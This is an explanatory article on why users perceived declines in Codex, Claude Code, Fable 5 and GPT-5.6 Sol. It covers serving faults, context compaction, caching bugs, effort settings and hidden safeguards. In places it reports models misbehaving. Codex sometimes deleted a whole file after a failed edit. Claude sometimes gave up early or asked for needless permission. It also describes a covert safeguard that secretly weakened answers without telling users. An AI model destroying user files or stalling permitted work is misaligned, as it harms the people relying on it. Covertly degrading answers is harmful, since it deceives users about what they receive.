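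The team first improved the CLI's feedback command so that users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment, and engineers could trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. In August, Anthropic had lacked a good way to connect complaints with their causes. The good results matter as much as the bad ones. If one group of servers handles 10% of requests but receives 30% of the bad reports, engineers know to examine that group. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

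OpenAI also simplified the system. All its employees switched to the setup that customers used, so that they would run into the same faults. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn code on or off for some users, and started removing 80 more. Even ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, so engineers could not test every combination of this many. But if one of the flags had been causing trouble, removing it could have fixed the problem without anyone learning the cause.

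### Two serving faults

To look for bad hardware, the squad ran evaluations on each type of hardware and built statistical models to test whether user retention varied with the servers, hardware, time of day, CLI version and several other factors. Some older machines did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the user data gave this some support, so OpenAI took them out of service. This was a serving fault, because the same model did worse on some machines than on others. Tibo does not say how much worse, or how many requests those machines had handled.

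The other serving fault made Codex change languages in the middle of an answer. In the published example, it explains in English where a project uses a certain function, then switches to Korean for the last sentence, which gives good advice on what to change if the user removes the function. The Thai greetings in Claude's answers, by contrast, had nothing to do with the subject.

The team traced the switches to constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. A bug in OpenAI's version produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but the software may have forced the model to split words into tokens in ways that a reader wouldn't notice but that would have been rare in the model's training data. The model could then have computed the scores for possible next tokens correctly,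 but from a strange input.

The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it explains some very odd screenshots but not a general decline. If each session carried the same independent risk, someone with 50 sessions in a week would have had at most a 12% chance of encountering it.

### Summaries of summaries

Compaction probably affected more people. When a long programming session nearly fills the model's context window, Codex asks the model to summarize the conversation, clears the window and starts again from the summary. Compaction is a product feature, and without it the user would have to start over.

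The team confirmed in its evaluations that Codex did worse the more often it compacted a session. One reason was that it sometimes summarized text that already contained an earlier summary. As a hypothetical example, if each summary kept 80% of the important details, about 51% would be left after three rounds. A user who found that Codex had lost an instruction from an hour earlier might well blame the model.

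The share of sessions with compaction had also been rising. Tibo does not say why, but longer sessions are probably not the main reason, since session length had stayed fairly steady for several weeks. The increase may have come from version 0.40 of the CLI, released about a week after GPT-5-Codex. According to the release notes, OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex the default model in that version and had it compact automatically at 220,000 tokens. As people installed the update, more of them would have had their sessions compacted without asking for it.

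If so, people who found Codex worse in long sessions after mid-September were right, and the cause was a deliberate change whose side effect OpenAI had underestimated. The team changed compaction to avoid summaries of summaries. It also added a warning, listed among OpenAI's changes for version 0.54, that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

### Habits of the model and of its users

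Codex edits files with a tool called apply_patch, which takes a list of lines to remove and lines to add. If the model gets the list wrong, the software prompts it to try again. Some users reported that after a failed edit, the model deleted the whole file and rewrote it. The file is lost if the user interrupts the model after the deletion or if the second edit also fails.

This was a habit of the model rather than a serving fault. OpenAI planned to train it out of future models and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits in the software. A system prompt can also influence such habits. According to OpenAI's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the Codex code, a developer estimated on September 30 that the model had made 22% of its edits in some tests without using apply_patch properly. After a change to the prompt, the developer found almost no such edits. But OpenAI lists both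 the change and its reversal in the notes for version 0.44, without giving a reason for the reversal.

Users had complained that tasks took much longer than before, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model had run a command, stopped when the time limit expired, and tried again with a longer limit. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent, but these retries were an inefficient form of persistence. They could make a task slow even when the servers responded quickly at every step.

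More people had also connected Codex to outside tools through MCP, a standard for linking AI models to other software. The model has to read a description of each tool and choose among them. Based on its evaluations, the team recommended simple setups. OpenAI doesn't say how much this change in use lowered the quality of the results.

The squad also made several checks that turned up nothing to explain a decline:

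| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| All CLI versions from 0.40 on | No decline. Version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens |
| Web search turned on | Did not contribute |
| Two months of changes to the prompts | Did not contribute |
| Tokens sent to the model by different versions of OpenAI's API over several months | Two extra line breaks around the list of tools, with no effect on quality |
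| Mistakes in choosing the folder to work in | No change in frequency |
| Delays across the system | Up to 50 milliseconds extra per request from slow authentication |

Comparing tokens was a particularly good check because, if the model receives the same tokens as before, the software that prepares the request cannot have made its answers worse.

### What "no large issue" means

The team wrote that it had "not found a conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of gradual changes in behavior and smaller faults. It published the share of sessions affected only for the language bug, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the decline the faults would account for together.

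The finding makes it unlikely that one type of server was giving much worse answers than the rest, because the evaluations would probably have revealed it. The team also had little reason to play down a large fault that it had found and repaired, since one large fault would have been easier to explain to angry customers than a list of small ones.

But evaluations that compare types of hardware in late October can't show whether every type had performed better in August, which would have required results from the same tests in August. The company says it runs evaluations continuously, but the report contains no scores over time. The comparison of CLI versions has a similar gap, because it started with version 0.40, when the complaints had already begun.

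The biggest known change in mid-September was the release of GPT-5-Codex, and the report doesn't compare it with the GPT-5 model that people had used in Codex before. A new model can be better on average and still worse at some people's work. The forum user who wanted the August version back also claimed that GPT-5 did better in other companies' programming tools than Codex did. If that was true, a search for serving faults might not have found the reason, because the difference could have been in the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* also said that the company would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex, so the weights might have changed even for people who kept the same settings.

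Averages can also hide a fault that makes the tool nearly useless for a few people, much as they hid Claude's misrouted requests at first.

### The slowdown found in January

The October search missed a fault of roughly this kind. The developer John Zachary Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the Codex CLI's code. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces the fault to a security measure OpenAI added to the code on September 30, 2025.

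When a program starts, it receives named values called environment variables, which it normally passes on to any program it starts. Some of them, such as LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on a Mac, tell programs where to find libraries, the shared code they depend on. An attacker who controls these variables can make a program load malicious code, so OpenAI had the Codex CLI delete them as it started, a kind of precaution known as process hardening.

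As a result, the commands that Codex ran didn't receive the variables either. A program for numerical work might fail to find its fast mathematics library and use a slow one without an error message. A program that needed a GPU might fall back on the CPU. The same command ran at full speed when the user typed it into a terminal.

In Fitch's test, a mathematical calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on GPUs but gives no timings to support them. In the release notes for version 0.80, which contained the fix, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than ten times and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

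OpenAI had first offered the hardening as an optional setting. Michael Bolin, an engineer at the company, made it standard because he saw no advantage in leaving it optional. According to the note accompanying OpenAI's fix, the hardening had seemed prudent but was not a response to a known security problem. On Linux it may not have protected Codex itself, because the official Linux version already ignored variables such as LD_PRELOAD, according to a comment in OpenAI's code. The program cleared them anyway, "just to be sure".

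Bolin fixed the fault by removing the hardening from the CLI. The log in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, dates the fix to 9:19 p.m. Pacific time on January 8, the day Fitch reported the fault. Fitch says he "shipped the upstream fix", which overstates his part, though his diagnosis made the fix possible. The fix also cites an earlier GitHub report of the same problem.

### How much the slowdown explains

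In a longer version of his account, addressed partly to recruiters, Fitch writes that OpenAI's specialists investigated for weeks without finding the root cause. He argues that their diagnostic tools couldn't detect code that ran before the tools had loaded. But the squad worked for five days and put much of its effort into the servers. This fault was in the product layer, in a program on the user's computer, so tracing a complaint to the hardware that ran the model would not have helped. The squad did test CLI versions from before and after the change and found no decline, as one would expect if nothing on its test machines needed the deleted variables.

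The fault cannot have started the complaints, which began around September 15. Fitch dates the first affected release, version 0.43, to October 1, and OpenAI's notes list the change under version 0.44, which came out about two days later. The fault also affected few people. The code deleted nothing on Windows, and most Linux and Mac users would have noticed no difference unless their work relied on libraries in unusual places, as scientific computing often does. The user who started the forum thread was complaining about the web version. Slow calculations also would not make Codex ignore a design or write bad code, at least not directly.

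To the people it did affect, though, the fault could have looked like a change in the model. If a test that normally takes 20 seconds slowed down by a factor of 11.3, it would take 226 seconds. If Codex gave it one minute, then two, then four, the first two attempts would fail and the third would succeed, after nearly seven minutes in total. Someone reading the session would see the model retrying with longer time limits, which is what the squad saw in October and attributed to GPT-5-Codex's persistence. Some of the sessions the squad saw may have come from computers with the deleted variables, but OpenAI has not said whether it later checked.

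## The decline of Claude Code, March–April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published a postmortem explaining why its programming assistant, Claude Code, had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic traced users' complaints to three changes in the product layer. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, and Claude Cowork, a related assistant for office work. Anthropic says its API was unaffected.

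| Change | Start | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 | April 7 (later for some subscribers) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning on every turn after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Medium effort

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each request. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on March 4.

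Anthropic announced the change in its release notes, where it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", and explained it in a dialog in the program. One developer still missed it, and told Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code (bcherny on Hacker News), that they had noticed only when the quality of the output "nosedived" and had lost about a day's work. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro subscribers could not change the setting in Cowork or the desktop app.

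The postmortem gives April 7 as the end of the medium default, but that date applies only to some users. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), that day's version restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used an API key or an outside cloud service. The list doesn't include subscribers to the individual plans, Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) shows that they got high effort back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 two weeks later. A Max subscriber who stayed with Opus 4.6 therefore had the lower default for about seven weeks, rather than the five implied by the postmortem.

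### A session under the caching bug

The model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every message. Most of it is normally still in the server's cache, and the cached part costs less, according to Anthropic's guide to caching. The cache expires after a pause, typically an hour for subscribers, and the server must then process the entire conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Cherny, in which someone returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

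The conversation also contains Claude's earlier reasoning. Developers can keep this reasoning for continuity or clear it to save space, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning when a user came back after an idle hour. The cache had expired by then, so a shorter conversation would be cheaper and faster to process. Claude Code was then supposed to let the reasoning build up again, but a bug made it keep only the latest block on every turn for the rest of the session.

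In this invented session, a programmer asks Claude to repair a login page and takes a long lunch after the second turn:

| Turn | What happens | Earlier reasoning Claude should receive | Earlier reasoning it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude finds the faulty file | None | None |
| 2 | Claude repairs the login page | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
| 3 | After lunch, Claude writes tests. It works out that an old function looks unused but that the mobile app needs it | Turn 2 | Turn 2 |
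| 4 | Claude improves an error message | Turns 2 and 3 | Turn 3 |
| 5 | The programmer asks Claude to tidy up the code | Turns 2, 3 and 4 | Turn 4 |

At turn 5, Claude's context still contains the files and its own edits, but not its reason for keeping the old function. It may delete the function and break the mobile app, or spend several minutes working out the reason again. To the programmer, Claude seems to have forgotten what it knew ten minutes ago. The bug was worse for people who sent a message while Claude was using a tool, because Claude then lost its reasoning about its current task.

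The same deletions also used up people's allowances. At turn 4, for example, Claude Code removed the reasoning from turn 2, which had been part of the previous request. The new request then matched the previous one only up to that point, so the server had to process everything after it again. This happened on every later turn.

Suppose a conversation contains 100,000 tokens, a new message adds 2,000, and reading a token from the cache uses a tenth as much of the user's allowance as processing it. A normal turn then uses as much as processing 12,000 tokens. If the deletion forces the server to reprocess the last 20,000 tokens of the existing conversation, the turn uses as much as processing 30,000, and if nothing in the cache is usable, 102,000. Anthropic has not published how much of each request missed the cache, but it believes these misses led to the complaints that allowances ran out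 too quickly.

Subscribers also ran out of tokens sooner for other reasons. On the day the bug appeared, Anthropic announced that they would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. VentureBeat reported that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Earlier in March, Anthropic had shortened the cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes for some requests, which one of its engineers confirmed was intentional. The bug and both changes could have affected a subscriber who ran out of tokens in early April.

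### Why tests and staff missed it

The faulty code passed human and AI reviews and several kinds of automated tests. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few tests include a pause that long. Anthropic calls such sessions a corner case, but they are routine for Willison, who had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

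Anthropic's employees often used different versions of Claude Code than its customers did. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, as did an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. If it also suppressed the bug for customers, fewer people may have been affected than the outcry suggests, but Anthropic gives no figure.

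A drop in the cache hit rate could have warned the team. In February, a member of the Claude Code team, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that the team had automatic alerts for a low hit rate and treated it as a serious incident. The postmortem doesn't mention these alerts. Perhaps too few sessions were affected to lower the average noticeably.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it gave the faulty code and the related code to two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, for review. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

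### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. The model tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) to 25 words. The line also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of testing had revealed no harm from the word limits in the prompt. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect. In one evaluation, the word limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

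A loss of this size is easy to miss, because a test needs roughly 2,900 attempts with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. Anthropic does not explain why the limits made the code worse. One possibility is that the text between tool calls also serves as notes, since the model reads it again at every later step.

InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic had removed the limits. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", come from other instructions. InfoQ also treats the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, though one person's experience is weak evidence.

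### How a product change imitates a weaker model

Lower effort reduced how much Claude could reason about a problem. The caching bug removed conclusions it had already reached, and the word limits restricted what it could write while working. Together, these changes could make Claude overlook complications, repeat itself and choose the first fix that seemed to work, as a less capable model would.

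The timing made the causes harder to separate. From March 26 to April 7, a programmer who took long breaks could have had both the lower effort setting and the caching bug, while one who worked without a break had only the lower effort setting. Between April 10 and April 16, a Team customer had none of the three problems, but a Max subscriber on Opus 4.6 still had the medium effort setting. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

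Users could have tested for a cause in the product layer by giving the same task to the same model through the API, at the same effort and without Claude Code's system prompt. This comparison would not have worked for the serving bugs of 2025, which also affected the API. Changing one setting at a time would also have helped. Nolan reported that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, told his followers in April that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even though he had set effort to the maximum. The caching bug could have caused his trouble, but the default effort setting could not, because he had overridden it.

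### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed user evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. On April 2, she filed a report on GitHub arguing that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The report covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) also contains the full text, and benvanik seems to be the developer whose sessions the report covered.

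| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are much better measures than a feeling that Claude has become dumber. Programmers generally read the surrounding code before they change it, and Claude was doing so less and less. The report also estimates that the typical block of reasoning shrank by 67%, from about 2,200 characters to about 720 in late February. Claude Code later hid the reasoning, but its length could still be estimated from the signature that came with each block, because the two lengths were closely related.

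The dates fit Anthropic's explanation badly, however. Most of the decline came before March 4, when the first of the three changes took effect. The logs end on April 1, so they cover only a week of the caching bug and none of the period with word limits. Reasoning was about as short after March 12 as in the first days of March, which suggests that the switch to medium effort did little to shorten it. InfoQ's conclusion that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes is true of the symptoms themselves but not of their timing.

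The early figures are also questionable. Claude edited 72 files without reading them in the first period. If this was 6.2% of all edits, Claude made only about 1,160 edits in that period, compared with about 14,900 in the last. The number of files read per edit was already falling during the supposedly good weeks, from 21.8 to 5.2. For February, the report lists 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 API requests. Every prompt needs at least one request, so some of the February logs are probably missing.

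This matters most for the report's estimate that the daily cost of the work, at an outside cloud service's prices, rose from $12 to $1,504. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* repeats these figures as a measure of the decline. But the developer had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, and some of the agents were starting other agents.

A small program that stopped Claude from giving up early or asking for needless permission activated 173 times after March 8 and never before. The developer had added its trigger phrases in response to specific incidents, so the program may not have existed before then.

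The report also tests the popular theory that Claude gets worse at busy times. After March 8, its reasoning was actually shorter outside working hours. The report still suggests rationing because the typical length varied 8.8-fold between hours, compared with 2.6-fold before March 8. The larger figure depends on an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the variation is again about 2.6-fold.

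Claude wrote the report and ended it with the plea "Please give me back my ability to think." The measurements don't depend on who wrote the report, but its interpretation of them often goes beyond what they support.

### Anthropic's reply and a possible fourth cause

Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much Claude thought. This addresses the report's claim that quality fell because Anthropic began hiding the reasoning in March, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning was shorter in February, when all of it was still visible.

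To explain the decline, Cherny named two other changes. One was the switch to medium effort, which he dated to March 3, too late to have had an effect in February. The other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think about each step. Anthropic had made it the default on February 9, when it launched Opus 4.6. That date fits much better, but the developer may also have switched models then, in which case the differences in the logs may partly be differences between the two models.

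A few hours later, Cherny reported on five transcripts from another user. All the requests had used high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off temporarily. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor answers.

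The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it thinks. Five transcripts are too few to show how often it set this badly, and Anthropic was still investigating. But the model presumably learned to do this in training, so if it often did it badly, part of the decline came from the model's weights, contrary to Anthropic's account.

### The benchmark claims

On April 7, a developer claimed in a widely shared post on X that someone had measured Claude to be 67% "dumber." The number appears to be Laurenzo's figure for the drop in the length of Claude's reasoning, which does not cause an equal drop in the number of problems Claude solves.

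Five days later, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, reported that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. It called this proof that Anthropic had nerfed the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of the difference came from a single answer.

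*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) gives two more figures. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nobody can check this figure without the tasks and the results from before and after the drop. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. These results show almost no difference between the two models, and they don't measure whether quality declined during March.

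### What Anthropic intended

Two of the three causes were deliberate decisions by Anthropic. It chose medium effort and told its users, and it wrote the word limits, though it did not expect them to make the code worse. The third, deleting reasoning on every turn, was unintentional.

Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is hard to reconcile with the lower effort setting unless "models" means only the weights. Anthropic's tests had shown that Claude was slightly less intelligent at medium effort, so it knowingly accepted some loss of quality, even if it underestimated how much users would mind. People who pay for Claude Code care about the quality of its work, whether that depends on the weights or another part of the product.

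When someone accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude Code, Cherny replied, "This is false," and pointed to the release notes and the dialog. He was right that the change wasn't secret, and most users could change the setting back, so this was not nerfing in the usual sense.

Shorter reasoning saves Anthropic computing power whatever the reason for it. Nothing the company has published settles whether that was also a motive. It denied any connection with a shortage of capacity or with Mythos, its new and more expensive model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). But Cherny had described medium effort as a good balance of intelligence, speed and cost, and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

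The users who felt dismissed have a stronger case. On April 11, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said that Anthropic had not found evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's decline. The day before, Anthropic had released the fix for a bug that made Claude forget its own reasoning. The release notes for that version list dozens of fixes, but none that clearly matches this one. Shihipar may not have known about the bug, or may have meant only the most extreme claims. Customers waited almost two more weeks for an explanation.

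Commenters in the Hacker News discussion also complained that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's report on GitHub while Cherny was still investigating adaptive thinking elsewhere. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Many users told Nolan's publication or wrote online that they felt "gaslit". Anthropic was right to dispute some of their evidence, which was poor, but the users were right that Claude Code was getting worse.

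Some users, including Maio, switched to Codex. But in July, Laurenzo's employer, AMD, announced that it would embed Claude across its engineering teams, Fortune (2026) reported. Under the same partnership, Anthropic will install up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, so AMD's decision may have had little to do with how well Claude Code was working.

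## Deliberate changes that users noticed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degraded its models. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened certain answers, and the company did not tell affected users.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners because of its skill at tasks such as hacking. To sell Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic said in its launch post that an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer three kinds of request instead: those concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using Claude's abilities to train a competing model. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and expected it in fewer than 5% of sessions.

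### The limit that users could not see

Anthropic described a fourth kind of request in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks, but not in the launch post. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, for example with training infrastructure or AI chip design, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the original wording of this passage, which Willison (2026) preserved.

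| Type of request | At launch, June 9 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | The same |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers most requests, with a notice | Opus 5 answers many requests that could also serve harmful ends, with a notice |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
| Frontier AI development | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer, without a notice | An Opus model answers, with a notice |

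Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. It could modify the prompt, which is a change in the product layer. It could add steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. A user who got a bad answer could not have distinguished any of these from a serving fault or an ordinary mistake by the model.

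Early prototypes would have looked even more like a malfunction. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), they caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations could therefore have encountered the limit often. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more traffic than the average customer, so the true share was probably lower.

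### Why researchers objected

AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) collects their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" helped the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior.

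Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power. He proposed instead that the lab with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work, and that everyone else have access (Fortune, 2026).

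Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was, and noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit was more practical. People can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with few false alarms. Secrecy helps against someone trying to get around the safeguard, but it requires keeping honest customers unaware too, including those the classifier flags by mistake, who wouldn't know to complain.

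By June 10, Anthropic had abandoned the secrecy and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, it visibly routed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and gave developers using the API a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026) welcomed these changes but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, which Anthropic has not done.

### Blocking biology on purpose

The biology safeguard was visible from the start. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". It knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but it believed the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

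Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, mocked the result on X. He wrote that the model would not help someone using AI to work on cancer, and would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part if they were working on Alzheimer's disease. He thought such restrictions slowed science and were bad for humanity overall.

Anthropic argues that helpful and harmful biology often involve the same work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the request for the venom component has little evidence of whether the user's purpose is helpful or harmful. Anthropic's tests also suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help that was not available elsewhere.

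The August revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People who asked Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms were now much less likely to be switched to another model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which was newer than Opus 4.8 but weaker than Fable 5 in biology. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers in these fields, who had the most to gain from the model, therefore benefited less from the revision than other people did, at least until they could join one of Anthropic's programs for vetted users.

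### How a fallback can still pass for a decline

A model switch can confuse users even when the app discloses it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app labels each rerouted answer with the model that wrote it, then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A user who misses the notice may think Fable 5 has become less intelligent.

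The cause can also be hard to find, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger them. If the user switches back to Fable 5, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger them again.

Anthropic's own test results show how safeguard fallbacks affect benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although their weights are identical. Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own, finished those tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, the two versions scored almost the same, at 80.3% and 80%. An outsider who ran only Terminal-Bench and didn't record the fallbacks could easily conclude that Anthropic had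 given the public a weaker model.

Anthropic has since extended the practice to its cheaper models. Requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about penetration testing or writing exploits may go to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Anthropic's help pages.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its "juice"

In July 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, users reported that its work had become shallower. They got the model to reveal a hidden setting called "juice", which controls how much it reasons, and found that its value had fallen from 960 to 128. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI denied that the company had nerfed the model but confirmed that it had temporarily changed the setting to trace excess usage.

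OpenAI confirmed that it had deliberately changed the reasoning setting and gave a reason. Users supplied the two numbers, concluded that the change had made Sol's work shallower, and suspected that OpenAI was saving money.

A model can report the number for one of its own settings by copying it if the setting is in the text it reads, such as a line in the system prompt. Otherwise its answer is a guess, like ChatGPT's explanations of why it could not write the name David Mayer.

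Agreement between users is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may invent the same number for everyone who asks the same question. Once a number has spread online, people also include it in their questions ("Is your juice 128?"), and the model may agree.

A change in the answer over time is harder to dismiss as the model's invention, because an invented number should stay about the same if the weights and input do. When the usual answer goes from 960 to 128 in fresh conversations, even though the question is worded identically and contains no number, the model's input or weights have probably changed. Together with Sottiaux's confirmation, this makes the users' reading of the setting fairly credible.

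Sol's juice fell by a factor of 7.5, but that does not show how much worse its answers became. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a juice of 128 means 7.5 times less reasoning, and failures do not increase in proportion as a model reasons less. The claim in April that Claude was 67% "dumber" rested on the mistaken assumption that they do. A better test would have given Sol the same tasks before and after the change and compared the results and the number of reasoning tokens.

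Still, the cut probably reduced quality somewhat. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how the model's performance changes with reasoning effort. OpenAI had also just introduced an effort level called max, which it said would give Sol "the most time to reason deeply". If the cut applied to people who had chosen max, they did not get the reasoning time OpenAI had described.

Sottiaux's reason is plausible. OpenAI may have run the test differently, but suppose, using invented figures, that a programming session uses 100 units of computing power, 60 for reasoning and 40 for reading files and earlier messages, when OpenAI had expected a total of 60. If engineers cut the reasoning by two-thirds and the total falls to 60, long reasoning could account for the excess. If the total barely changes, they should look for something else, such as a cache that has stopped working. However, a company that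 wanted to save computing power would make the same change, and outsiders could not tell which reason was behind it.

AIScroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* reports that in May the "Heavy" reasoning option disappeared for some subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan, while others still had all four options. OpenAI had not announced a change. On May 21 and 22, Codex users on Reddit complained of worse code, repeated wrong edits and usage allowances that ran out sooner. AIScroll is a weak source, and it offers no evidence that the missing option and the Codex complaints had the same cause. But the option disappeared for only some subscribers, which suggests a gradual rollout or an experiment.

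### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

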